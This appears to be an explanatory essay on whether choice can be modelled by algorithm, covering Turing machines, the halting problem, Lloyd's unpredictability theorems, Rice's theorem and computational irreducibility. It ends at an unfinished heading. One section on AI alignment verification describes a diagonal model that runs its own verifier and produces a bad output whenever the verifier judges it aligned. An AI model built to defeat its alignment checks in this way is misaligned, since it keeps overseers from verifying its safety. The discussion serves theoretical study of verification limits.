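# Can Choice Be Modelled by an Algorithm? Turing Machines, Uncomputable Dynamics and Free Choice

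## What does it mean to model an agent as a Turing machine?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot calculate. It grew out of logic in the 1930s, and philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have since applied its results to human choice. For example, if a person in a café chooses tea over coffee, could a computer program have produced that choice, and could another program have predicted it? In *Theorem of Human Unpredictability*, the MIT professor Seth Lloyd uses a similar example, the choice between coffee and decaf at four in the afternoon, to ask how anyone can choose freely if physical law determines everything in advance.

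Producing a person's choice by algorithm requires only that a program exists that gives the same result as the person. To predict the choice, someone must also have that program, know the situation, and get the answer before the person chooses.

### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) compares a person calculating on paper to a simple machine. The machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A head scans one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines everything the machine does. Each rule has the form "in state *q*, scanning symbol *s*, write symbol *s′*, move one square left or right, and go to state *q′*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a two-state example that prints 0101… without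 end. In the first state, the machine writes 0, moves right and changes to the second state; in the second, it writes 1, moves right and changes back.

Modern versions add a halting state, in which the machine stops and leaves its output on the tape. A function is *computable* if some Turing machine outputs its value for every input after finitely many steps. The tape never runs out and there is no time limit, so some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. For the same reason, if no Turing machine computes a function, the obstacle is not a lack of time or memory.

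A rule table is a finite text, so it can be written on a tape. Turing used this to design a *universal machine*, one fixed machine that takes the rule table of any other machine, together with an input, and carries out that machine's steps. Programs can therefore serve as data for other programs. Any attempt to predict an algorithmic agent with an algorithm relies on this, and so does the proof below that some questions about programs have no general method for answering them.

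The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church put forward independently, says that Turing machines can carry out every algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) states it more precisely as the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function for which an "effective" method exists. An effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions and reaches its result in finitely many steps. A human being could carry it out with paper and pencil, and it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, give the usual evidence for the thesis, which is that several very different definitions of computability turned out to define the same functions and that nobody has found a counterexample.

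Church and Turing argued only about what a clerk can calculate by rote, but people often stretch their thesis further. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1992 that, given the thesis, it follows trivially that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis rejects this inference because Church's and Turing's arguments do not support a claim about physical systems. For the study of choice, the fourth condition matters most, because it excludes insight from an effective method. The dispute is over whether choosing involves something that rote work excludes. Settling it would require a claim about nature, such as the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy and which remains an open question.

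### An agent as a function

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, numbers all the agents, or "deciders", and models decider *d* as a Turing machine whose input *k* describes a yes-or-no problem. The machine outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no, or it runs for ever and outputs nothing, like a person who never makes up their mind. In the café, *k* would be a finite string of symbols encoding everything that affects the order, including the menu, the hour, and the person's thirst and memories. The input has to include memories because someone who orders tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday from the same menu would otherwise give two outputs for one input, which a function cannot do.

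To reach this model, Lloyd assumes that deciders are physical systems that obey the laws of physics, and that a Turing machine can simulate those laws, with an added module for random events if necessary. The second assumption amounts to the physical Church–Turing thesis. Anyone who thinks that no algorithm can model choice will reject Lloyd's argument at this assumption, before any theorem is applied.

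The random module also changes what modelling means. If chance partly determines what a person orders, a program may reproduce the odds (tea seven times in ten, say) without reproducing the person's order on a given day.

Describing an agent as a function from situations to acts leaves out how long the agent takes to choose and the steps it follows. A machine that takes a century to choose from a menu may compute the same function as one that takes a second. Copeland and Shagrir point out that a Turing machine can also match an algorithm's inputs and outputs while using different steps. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that all update at once. A Turing machine can simulate the grid, but it changes only one square at a time and so cannot update all the cells at once.

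Interaction is harder to account for. The function receives its whole input at the start, whereas a customer asks the waiter what is fresh, hears the answer and thinks again. One could treat the entire conversation so far as the input and the customer's next remark as the output. The mathematics still works, but the waiter's replies then come from outside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Turing machines reports a recent argument that the Turing machine does not satisfactorily explain how interactive computation works, even if one does not claim that interaction computes anything new.

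Finally, two agents may compute the same function for different reasons. One customer might weigh the caffeine against a night's sleep, while another follows instructions on a card in their wallet. So if an agent's function is computable, we know that some program matches the agent's acts, but not whether the agent does anything resembling what the program does. An uncomputable function would be stronger evidence, because it would mean that no algorithm underlies the agent's choices.

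### The halting problem

The standard example of an uncomputable function comes from the *halting problem*, the problem of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, since a program still running after a million years might stop the year after. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the now-familiar proof that no algorithm solves the problem for every program and input.

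Suppose that a program *H* solves the problem. For every program *p* and input *x*, *H* finishes its work and outputs "stops" if *p* stops on *x*, and "runs on" if it does not. Now build a program *D* with *H* as a component. *D* takes the text of a program *p* as its input and does this:

1. Run *H* on the pair (*p*, *p*), to find out whether *p* stops when its input is its own text.
2. If *H* outputs "stops", enter an endless loop.
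3. If *H* outputs "runs on", stop.

*D* is a program, so it can be run on its own text. If *D* stops, *H* must have output "stops" for the pair (*D*, *D*), but then step 2 puts *D* in an endless loop. If *D* never stops, *H* must have output "runs on", but then step 3 makes *D* stop. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so *H* does not exist.

This is a *diagonal argument*. The argument uses a table that lists every program down the side and again, as an input, along the top. Each cell records whether the program stops on that input. *D* reverses the entries on the diagonal, where each program is given its own text as input. It therefore differs from the first program on the first input, from the second on the second, and so on, even though *D* is itself a program and should be on the list.

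Textbooks usually credit the result to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this proof there. Turing designed his machines to run for ever, and he asked whether a given machine would keep printing digits without end. The logician Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis published the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing some credit, since the framework was his.

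The conclusion is only that no *single* program is right about *all* programs. For any program that is offered as a solution and always outputs one of the two words, the construction yields a particular *D* on which that program is wrong. But *D* is an ordinary algorithm, only a few lines longer than the program that gets it wrong. It either stops or does not, and a one-line program that prints the correct word is right about it. It would be absurd to conclude from the theorem that *D* is not an algorithm, yet people make the same mistake about human agents when they infer "this person is not an algorithm" from "no algorithm predicts everyone".

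### Why a finite set of choices is always computable

A program can reproduce any finite list of choices. If somebody chose tea, the program "print *tea*" produces that choice. For a thousand choices, a program can store a table of the thousand situations and the act chosen in each, and look up the answer. A program can even store a lifetime of choices. A person who makes a hundred yes-or-no decisions a day for eighty years makes 2.92 million of them, and a list of the answers, in order, takes up about 365 kilobytes.

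The answer to the opening question about producing the choice is therefore yes, whatever the person is like and however the choice came about. But this answer is trivial, because the table explains nothing. Somebody has to fill it in, normally after the event, and it gives no output for situations it doesn't list. Computability requires only that a suitable program exist, not that anyone know which one it is. For example, some table correctly lists which of the first million programs stop, even if no one ever manages to identify it.

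Turing made a similar point about a sequence whose *n*-th digit records whether *n* is the number of a machine that prints digits for ever. No machine computes this sequence. As far as Turing knew, people might still be able to work out any given number of its digits, "but not by a uniform process". After enough digits, they would need an essentially new method to find more.

Last Tuesday's order therefore can't be uncomputable, however mysterious it was. Only an infinite family of cases can be uncomputable, such as all the situations a person could face, or a series of choices that never ends. Nobody faces infinitely many cases, so a claim that an agent's choices are uncomputable has to be about what the agent *would* do across an unlimited range of possible situations.

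### Determined, random, predictable, computable

Four properties are often confused in this literature. An outcome is *determined* if the past and the laws in force together allow only that outcome. It is *random* if it occurs by chance, with a specific probability. It is *predictable in practice* if people can usually say beforehand what it will be, using resources they actually have. A sequence of outcomes is *computable* if an algorithm generates it.

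| Infinite sequence | Fixed in advance? | Does an algorithm generate it? | Can people predict the next item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-random generator | Yes | Yes | Hardly, without the seed |
| Halting answers | Yes | No | In the easy cases |
| Fair coin | No | No, with probability 1 | Half the time |
| Coin that lands heads 999 times in 1,000 | No | No, with probability 1 | Nearly always |

A pseudo-random generator is a short program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long run of digits that look random. Anyone who has the program and the seed can reproduce every digit. Without the seed, the digits of a well-designed generator are very hard to predict, even though the process that produces them is computable and fully determined.

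The answers to the halting problem can be written as a sequence of digits. If all programs are numbered, the *n*-th digit is 1 if program *n* stops when run on its own text and 0 if it does not. Every digit has a definite value, but no algorithm can generate them all. Such an algorithm could replace *H* in the proof above, which only applies *H* to a program paired with itself, so the same proof rules it out. Whether a physical process could follow such a sequence is a separate question. The digits also don't behave like coin tosses, since many programs contain no loops and obviously stop.

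With probability 1, no program generates the infinite sequence produced by a fair coin. Programs can be put in a numbered list, and each generates at most one infinite sequence. The chance that the coin matches a particular sequence for *n* tosses is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows, and adding up a zero for every program on the list still gives zero. The same argument applies to the lopsided coin, because its chance of matching a particular sequence is at most 0.999ⁿ, which also shrinks to zero, only more slowly. A person who took tea on all but one morning in a thousand, with the exceptions left to pure chance, would be very predictable, yet over an endless series of mornings their orders would almost certainly be uncomputable.

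### The dilemma of determinism and chance

An older problem underlies these distinctions, which is that determinism seems to leave no room for freedom. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. If it is true, the customer's order of tea followed from laws and events that were in place before the customer was born, and the customer controls neither. In the 1920s quantum mechanics seemed to the astronomer Arthur Eddington to offer a way out, and he wrote in 1928 that science had withdrawn its moral opposition to free will. Lloyd recounts how this hope faded. When people toss a coin because they cannot decide, the toss determines the choice and they do not. Srinivas and Srikanth (2012) attribute the difficulty to the concept itself, because free will combines freedom, which suggests indeterminism, with control, which suggests determinism.

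The main positions are answers to this dilemma. *Compatibilism* is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and *incompatibilism* is the view that it cannot. *Hard determinists* are incompatibilists who accept determinism and conclude that nobody has free will. *Libertarians* (in a non-political sense) are incompatibilists who hold that people do have free will and that determinism is therefore false. They must explain how the agent, rather than chance, settles the choice. Some sceptics think that people lack free will whether or not determinism is true.

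An agent that is a plain Turing machine, with no random module, falls under the first half of the dilemma, since its rules and input fix what it does. An agent does not escape the dilemma merely by not being a Turing machine. A customer could order tea or coffee according to the successive answers to the halting problem. No algorithm generates these orders, but every one of them was fixed all along, so an incompatibilist has the same complaint as before. If the customer instead follows a fair coin's tosses, the sequence of orders is almost certainly uncomputable too, and the customer has no more control than the coin gives them. A libertarian who appeals to uncomputability still has to explain what makes the uncomputable process the agent's own doing.

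## Can one algorithm predict every agent's choices?

A *predictor* is an algorithm that takes a description of an agent and its situation and outputs the agent's choice. A lookup table filled in after the choice is not a predictor. Lloyd argued in 2012, in a volume marking the centenary of Turing's birth, that no single predictor works for every agent.

Lloyd numbers the deciders and the yes-or-no problems. Let *f*(*d*, *k*) be decider *d*'s answer to problem *k*, which is "yes", "no" or, if *d* deliberates for ever, "never decides". A universal predictor would be a program *P* that computes *f*(*d*, *k*) for every pair in finitely many steps. Lloyd states that a simple extension of the halting proof rules out *P*, but does not give it. The extension can use either a reduction or a diagonal agent, and the version with a diagonal agent proves slightly more.

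### The reduction from the halting problem

A reduction shows that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve another. Suppose that *P* exists, and take any program *p* and input *x*. We can then write a new decider that ignores the problem it receives, runs *p* on *x*, and answers yes if *p* halts. In the café, this decider would be a customer who orders tea when a certain calculation finishes, and orders nothing until then.

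A program can write this decider by pasting *p* and *x* into a template. We can then use *P* to find out what the decider does with, say, problem 0. The correct value is "yes" if *p* stops on *x* and "never decides" if *p* runs for ever. Since *P* always outputs the correct value, *P* and the template together would solve the halting problem for every program and input. No algorithm can do that, so *P* does not exist. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) uses the same reduction as a step towards a theory of free choice.

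### The diagonal agent

The other proof constructs an agent that *P* gets wrong. Deciders have numbers, so a decider's number can also serve as the number of a problem. Call the agent *contrary*:

```
contrary(k):
    prediction = P(k, k)
    if prediction is "yes":            answer "no"
    if prediction is "no":             answer "yes"
    if prediction is "never decides":  answer "yes"
```

If *P* is a program, so is *contrary*, which means *contrary* has a number *c* on the list of deciders. When *contrary* is given problem *c*, its first line runs *P* on the pair (*c*, *c*), so *P* has to predict *contrary*'s own answer. If *P* outputs "yes", *contrary* answers no. If *P* outputs "no" or "never decides", *contrary* answers yes. *P* is wrong in every case, so it is not a universal predictor.

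*Contrary* contains its own copy of *P*, so nobody has to show it the prediction. Whether an agent can always defy a prediction that somebody else shows it is a separate question. *Contrary* also doesn't need to have its own number in advance, because it is given that number as the problem.

The reduction depends entirely on requiring the predictor to output "never decides" when an agent never reaches a decision. This might seem to make the result unimportant, since a predictor arguably needn't cover such agents. Without that requirement, an algorithm can correctly predict every decision an algorithmic agent makes by running decider *d* on problem *k* and reporting the answer. If the agent never decides, the algorithm runs for ever.

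*Contrary* also defeats any predictor that always gives an answer, even if we ignore its mistakes about agents who never decide. Because the predictor always answers, *contrary* always reaches a decision, and the predictor is wrong about that decision. An algorithm that tries to cover every agent must therefore run for ever on some questions or be wrong about some choices that agents really make.

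Any predictor that always answers must be wrong about infinitely many agents who decide. If it made only finitely many mistakes about them, a programmer could add a table of corrections and obtain a perfect predictor, which cannot exist. Lloyd adds, from research on approximate versions of the halting problem, that better algorithms can keep lowering the failure rate, but each still fails some fraction of the time.

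### Rice's theorem

We often want to know about people's character rather than a single choice, such as whether an official would ever take a bribe or whether two customers always order the same thing. The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can answer even one such question correctly for all programs.

By Rice's theorem, every *non-trivial* property of a program's behaviour is undecidable. A program's behaviour is the outputs it gives for its inputs, so if two programs behave identically, either both have the property or neither does. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, and an algorithm can easily check, for example, whether a program is less than a thousand lines long.

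The proof extends the reduction above. As an example, we can call an agent corrupt if it accepts a bribe in at least one situation. An agent that never decides anything is not corrupt. Given a corrupt agent *b*, we can build a new agent for any program *p* and input *x*. It first runs *p* on *x* and, if that run ends, does whatever *b* would do. If *p* halts on *x*, the new agent behaves exactly like *b* and is corrupt. If *p* doesn't halt, the new agent never does anything, so it never accepts a bribe. A test for corruption that worked on all programs would therefore solve the halting problem. If the agent that never decides anything does have the property, as with never accepting a bribe, the same proof works with an agent *b* that lacks it.

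Lloyd's theorem doesn't settle whether broad traits are easier to predict than particular choices. Rice's theorem shows that they are not, at least for a method that has to work on every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether an "intelligent moral machine" could compute a given function. The paper notes that the theorem does not prevent a machine from answering this question for a particular function.

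### Everyone, or this one?

By Lloyd's theorem, for every predictor there is an agent that it gets wrong, but the agent can differ from one predictor to another. For any single choice, some predictor is right, since a one-line program can print the correct answer. A different program from *P* can easily predict even *contrary*, by running *P* on (*c*, *c*) and reversing the result.

Some agents have no algorithm that perfectly predicts their choices on all possible problems, even one designed for that agent alone. A copy of the agent will match every decision the agent makes, but it may run forever, and for some agents any predictor that always gives an answer will sometimes be wrong. Martin Davis defined the halting problem separately for each machine, and Hamkins and Nenu note that for a universal machine this individual problem is already as hard as the general one. A clerk who has unlimited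 paper and carries out whatever instructions arrive on a slip is an agent of this kind. An algorithm that could always tell whether the clerk will finish would solve the halting problem for every program, because any program could be on the slip.

But the clerk, *contrary* and all the deciders in the reduction are algorithms, so their unpredictability is no evidence that an agent does something no program can do.

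Real people can also be very predictable. In a 2006 book, Lloyd describes having lunch regularly at a Santa Fe restaurant, studying the menu for a long time and then always ordering the half plate of chile rellenos. Lloyd felt that anything was possible until the moment of ordering, but Lloyd's wife knew the order every time. This is compatible with the theorem, which implies only that a universal method must fail in at least one case and gives no reason to expect failure in this one.

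Lloyd nevertheless thinks that uncomputability helps to explain why people feel free. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, reply with Selmer Bringsjord's objection to a similar argument by the physicist Stephen Wolfram. An agent whose choices are hard to predict may seem free, but it does not follow that the agent is free. Lloyd's conclusion is compatible with this objection, because it allows incompatibilists to treat the theorem as an explanation of the illusion of freedom.

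### Agents that one algorithm can predict

The theorem depends on agents having unlimited memory. Suppose instead that an agent is deterministic and has *n* bits of memory, including the space that holds the problem and its place in its own program. It can be in at most 2ⁿ states, and once it returns to an earlier one, it must repeat the same steps for ever. A predictor therefore only has to run a copy of the agent for 2ⁿ steps, because a copy that has not answered by then never will.

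This single method works for every agent whose memory limit we know. *Contrary* is not a counterexample, because it would have to contain the predictor. A predictor for all *n*-bit agents must store a copy of the agent and a step counter, which takes more memory than an *n*-bit agent has. Lloyd's example of a predictable decider is a thermostat, which has just two states, "too cold" and "OK". For larger agents the method is infeasible in practice. Predicting an agent with only 300 bits might take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

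If a human brain can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, then a person without a notebook is a bounded agent too, and the theorem does not apply to them. Lloyd concedes that uncomputability results assume unlimited time and memory and may not carry over directly to real problems. To address this, he offers a separate theorem about agents with a time limit.

A single method can also predict every agent that always decides, even if the agent's memory has no limit. The predictor runs a copy of the agent and waits for its decision. If *contrary* uses this simulator as its *P*, it is not a counterexample, because it does not always decide. When it receives its own number, it starts a simulation of itself, which starts another, and so on, so it never answers.

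We may not know which agents always decide, because "decides every problem" is a non-trivial property of behaviour and Rice's theorem makes it undecidable. Even when we can predict each of an agent's choices, we may still be unable to answer questions about the whole pattern. Consider a customer who, on day *k*, runs some program *p* for *k* steps, then orders coffee if *p* has stopped and tea if it has not. This customer always decides, and anyone can work out the order for any given day. But asking whether the customer will ever order coffee is the halting problem for *p*, so no algorithm can answer it for all such customers.

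Logicians have studied this situation for the *primitive recursive* functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. Such programs always stop. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) notes that Rice's theorem is false for this class. For example, an algorithm can run such a program on problem 7 to decide whether it answers yes. But it is undecidable whether such a program gives the same output for every input. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) identifies exactly which properties are decidable in this and similar classes.

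### Random and quantum steps

Including agents that toss coins can't make it easier to predict every agent. A predictor can give only the odds of these agents' answers, but a method for predicting the odds for all agents would still have to be right about *contrary*, which tosses no coins and answers with probability 1.

Letting the predictor toss coins does not help either. Suppose a coin-tossing predictor outputs the correct answer to each question with probability greater than one half. An ordinary program could work through the possible sequences of tosses, shortest first, until one answer had more than half of the total probability, and then output that answer. This program would be a predictor with no random steps, which the diagonal argument has already ruled out. Quantum computers also compute no function that a Turing machine cannot, because a Turing machine can simulate them, though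 perhaps much more slowly.

Lloyd goes too far in concluding that unpredictability arises from uncomputability whether the agents are deterministic, random or quantum-mechanical. If a customer orders by tossing a fair coin, only chance prevents us from predicting the order, whereas *contrary* involves no chance. An agent that combined the two would be unpredictable for two separate reasons.

### Language-model agents

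Memory affects whether an algorithm can predict an AI system's choices. A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece and can read only a limited stretch of text, its context window, at a time. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that a model with a finite window and no randomness is equivalent to a machine with finitely many states, so an algorithm can predict it by the counting method above. If the model can also read and write an unlimited external memory, the combined system is *Turing-complete*, meaning it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. In the proof, a chain of notes serves as the tape. The model reads one note and its neighbours, rewrites the note, and moves along the chain.

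How an agent accesses its memory also matters. Viriyasuthee analyses agents that split a task into subtasks and return to the main task when each one ends. Their memory works like a stack of plates, where only the top plate is within reach. These agents are weaker than Turing machines even if the stack can grow without limit, and an algorithm can still determine whether such an agent ever stops on a given input.

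In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They prove that a single transformer that calculates with finite precision is not Turing-complete, and cannot even evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length correctly. But an agent that combines a memory and a few simple tools with such transformers, which decide on and execute each step, is Turing-complete. Each cycle of the agent performs one step of a Turing machine, and the memory it needs can grow with the number of steps.

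So Lloyd's theorem and Rice's theorem apply to these designs only if someone keeps adding storage. *Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) states this assumption and describes its universality theorem as a restatement of earlier results. An agent running on a fixed set of disks has finite memory, so it is predictable in principle. The proofs also concern specially constructed agents that make no mistakes. When Qiao and colleagues tested real models on 1,300 arithmetic problems, an agent built on the model GLM4.5-air solved 83%, compared with 73% for the model alone.

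### Machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, try to avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem by restricting the class of machines. They assume that designers have a computable "judge", a function that approves or rejects each output of an AI system. The system is *aligned* if the judge approves its output for every input. Alignment in this sense is a non-trivial property of behaviour, so no algorithm can decide it for all systems. They illustrate this with a model closely related to *contrary*. It contains the supposed verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and produces a bad output if the verifier classifies the model as aligned.

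One proposal is to build only systems that always stop. A simple neural network, for example, does a fixed amount of calculation on an input of fixed size. If the input has *L* bits, a verifier can try all 2ᴸ inputs and pass each output to the judge, so alignment becomes decidable. Checking every input is still infeasible in practice, because even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which gives about 10²³⁶ possible inputs.

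Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. The judge checks each output as the system produces it, and the filter replaces any rejected output with a harmless one. This avoids prediction, but the system has to produce an output for the judge to check. If a programmer runs a language model in a loop so that it acts as an agent, the loop may never end, and the problem becomes undecidable again. A counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps solves this. Melo and colleagues stress that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, but the system may still be misaligned.

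They also write that if a system is guaranteed to halt, its other non-trivial properties are decidable. This holds for their networks because the inputs have a fixed size, but the customer who runs *p* for *k* steps is a counterexample when inputs can be of any length.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the restriction does not remove the problem. An exhaustive search can check any one finite system, although in the worst case the check is likely to be intractable. But whether a guarantee holds for all finite systems is undecidable. This follows from a theorem proved in 1950 by the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot. It states that no algorithm can tell, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof represents a Turing machine's run as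 a grid of moments and tape squares, and a finite grid that records a complete run exists exactly when the machine stops.

The argument then turns to systems that rewrite their own programs. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to show that, for certain kinds of rewriting, no algorithm can tell for every system whether a safety property will survive the next change. The paper concludes that a lasting certificate of safety is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. This does not follow, because we may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe even if no algorithm can decide the question for every system. For example, a program whose *n*-th version answers every question with the number *n* never stops changing what it computes, but it is easy to prove that every version will always give an answer, a property the paper itself uses as an example.

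## Do the limits remain when decisions must be made in finite time?

The proofs about universal predictors allow an agent to deliberate forever, which real agents can rarely do. Lloyd gives the example of a dog that has to fight if it has not decided to flee by a certain point. We can add such a deadline to the model by counting silence at the deadline as "no". Every decision is then computable, because a predictor can run a copy of the agent until the deadline and report its answer, or "no" if the copy has not answered. This works even for *contrary*, the agent that reverses a prediction of its own answer. Lloyd's second theorem addresses how long the prediction takes.

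### Deciders with a deadline

The theorem adapts a 1965 argument by the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. Let *T* be a computable function that grows with its input. A decider *d* facing problem *k* has *T*(*n*) steps to answer, where *n* is the combined length of *d* and *k* in bits. For example, if *T*(*n*) = *n*², a 1,000-bit decider facing a 1,000-bit problem has four million steps. The official answer is "yes" if the decider answers yes in time, and "no" if it answers no or misses the deadline.

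These answers fill an infinite table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem. Its top corner might look like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes | no |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| *g* | no | yes | no | yes |

The function *g* flips each answer on the diagonal, so *g*(*k*) is the opposite of decider *k*'s official answer to problem *k*. Every row *k* therefore differs from *g* at problem *k*, so no decider computes *g* within the deadline.

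Now suppose that a general method could find the entry in any cell within that cell's own time limit. We could then write a version of *contrary* that, given problem *k*, uses the method on the cell (*k*, *k*) and answers the opposite. Let *c* be this decider's number. On problem *c*, the method has to work out the decider's own answer within the decider's own time limit. It finishes in time, so the decider gives the opposite answer in time, and the method was wrong. (Lloyd ignores the few steps that the decider needs to copy its input and reverse the result. Strictly, the proof rules out methods that finish with those steps to spare.)

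A slower method can still be right. The decider misses its deadline while the method is working out the cell (*c*, *c*), and a missed deadline counts as "no". The method then correctly reports "no", and the decider answers "yes" too late for it to count.

This limit is much weaker than the one for agents with unlimited time, because *g* is computable. To find *g*(*k*), we run decider *k* on problem *k* until the deadline and reverse the official answer. Lloyd notes that, by Hartmanis and Stearns's result, about *T*² steps are enough. According to *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011), a universal machine with several tapes needs fewer, because it is slower than the machine it imitates only by a logarithmic factor. If the deadline is a million steps, *T*² is a million million, whereas the logarithmic factor gives only about twenty million, ignoring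 constants that depend on the machines' design.

### Does prediction cost more on average?

Lloyd states the theorem carefully, saying that a general method must *sometimes* take longer than the agent. Elsewhere in the paper he makes the stronger claim that anyone predicting our decisions must put in, on average, at least as much computational effort as we do. The proof doesn't support this. For each method, it constructs one decider that the method takes longer to predict than the decider takes to decide. Padding that decider's program with useless instructions produces any number of near-copies, but the proof doesn't cover other deciders. An average also requires a population to average over, and Lloyd doesn't specify one.

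Suppose that most customers in a café run a program that counts to a million and then orders tea, and that they finish well before the café closes. A predictor could check each customer's program for this pattern, report "tea" at once if the pattern is there, and otherwise run a copy of the program. It would always be right, and on average it would do far less computation than the customers. Establishing Lloyd's stronger claim would require showing that typical agents have no such shortcuts.

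The theorem also measures time in steps rather than seconds. If a prediction takes twenty times as many steps as the decision, but the predictor's computer performs steps a thousand times as fast as the agent, the prediction is ready in a fiftieth of the time the decision takes. Zwirn and Delahaye make the same point about running an old computer's program on a new one. The number of steps also depends on the machine. A Turing machine with one tape needs on the order of *l*² steps to check whether a text of *l* letters reads the same backwards, while a machine with two tapes needs only on the order of *l*. For a thousand letters, that is roughly a million steps against a few thousand.

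Lloyd accepts that a computer simulating a person's brain faster than real time might present them with a difficult decision before they had reached it themselves, which he thinks would be demoralising. He also accepts that a neuroscientist monitoring someone's neural signals might predict a decision before the person knows it.

Faster hardware doesn't help an agent predict itself, because the prediction and the decision run on the same machine. Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself. This is true of an agent that predicts itself by running a complete copy of itself, but self-prediction doesn't always require that. We could program a universal decider to answer "yes" to problem 7 immediately, and to answer "yes" just as quickly when asked what it will say to problem 7. It would then know that decision in advance with almost no computation. The theorem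 rules out only a quick method that works for all of its decisions.

### A test for believing oneself free

Lloyd uses these results to design a "Turing test" for free will. In Turing's original test, people question a computer that tries to pass as human. In Lloyd's version the agent questions itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by recursive reasoning, meaning any process that a Turing machine could simulate in principle?
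3. Can I simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Lloyd thinks that an agent that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat is a decider, since it compares the temperature with a setting and turns the furnace on or off. It also passes the second question as worded, but it fails the third because a device with two states cannot hold a model of itself or of anything else.

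A smartphone's operating system does better. It decides which apps run, when to interrupt them and how to share memory among them. It can simulate other computers, provided someone adds memory when it needs more. It must also represent itself to some extent, because it allocates memory and processor time to its own operations. It can generally determine what it will decide only by running its algorithms. Lloyd concludes that the operating system meets the criteria, and that meeting them does not require consciousness.

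The fourth question is only a check, and Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. That is too harsh, since the universal decider above can truthfully say that it predicts some of its decisions. The test also assumes that the agent has beliefs about itself. Lloyd admits that a trivial automaton could be hard-wired to answer yes, yes, yes, no, and replies that an automaton that cheats on a self-administered test harms only itself. Before he introduces the test, he writes that the operating system seems to meet all the criteria required *for free will*, but his results bear only on whether a decider is likely to believe it has free will.

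### Computational irreducibility

Lloyd's theorem guarantees that every general method is slow for some agent. Wolfram claims in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that, for many individual processes, no method of finding the outcome is much shorter than running the process itself. He calls this *computational irreducibility*, and his standard examples are cellular automata.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), that all update at once. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a new colour to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Under rule 30, a cell becomes black if its left neighbour is black, or if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, but not if both of these conditions hold. Rule 158 is the same except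 that a cell also becomes black when it and both of its neighbours are black. Starting from a single black cell, the two rules produce these rows:

```
          rule 158       rule 30
row 0         1             1
row 1        111           111
row 2       11101         11001
row 3      1110011       1101111
row 4     111011101     110010001
```

Rule 158 has a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that every even row repeats the block 1110 and ends in 1, while every odd row is 111 followed by repetitions of 0011. We can therefore write down the 2,001 digits of row 1,000 directly, whereas computing them row by row takes about a million cell updates. Zwirn and Delahaye see no comparable shortcut for rule 30, or for rule 110, which Matthew Cook proved can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

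Wolfram suspects that the brain is like rule 30. Its components presumably follow definite laws, but its overall behaviour corresponds to an irreducible computation, so no simpler law would let anyone work out what a person will do. Wolfram thinks this is the origin of the "apparent freedom of human will". He notes that we might naturally say of such an automaton that it "just decides to do this or that", although each cell plainly has no freedom.

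An irreducible process is still computable. A computer can work out any row of rule 30 by applying the rule enough times, and a laptop will reach row 1,000 long before a person working by hand. Like uncomputability, irreducibility applies only to infinite families of cases, since the fastest program for a single row just prints that row without applying the rule.

### Making irreducibility precise

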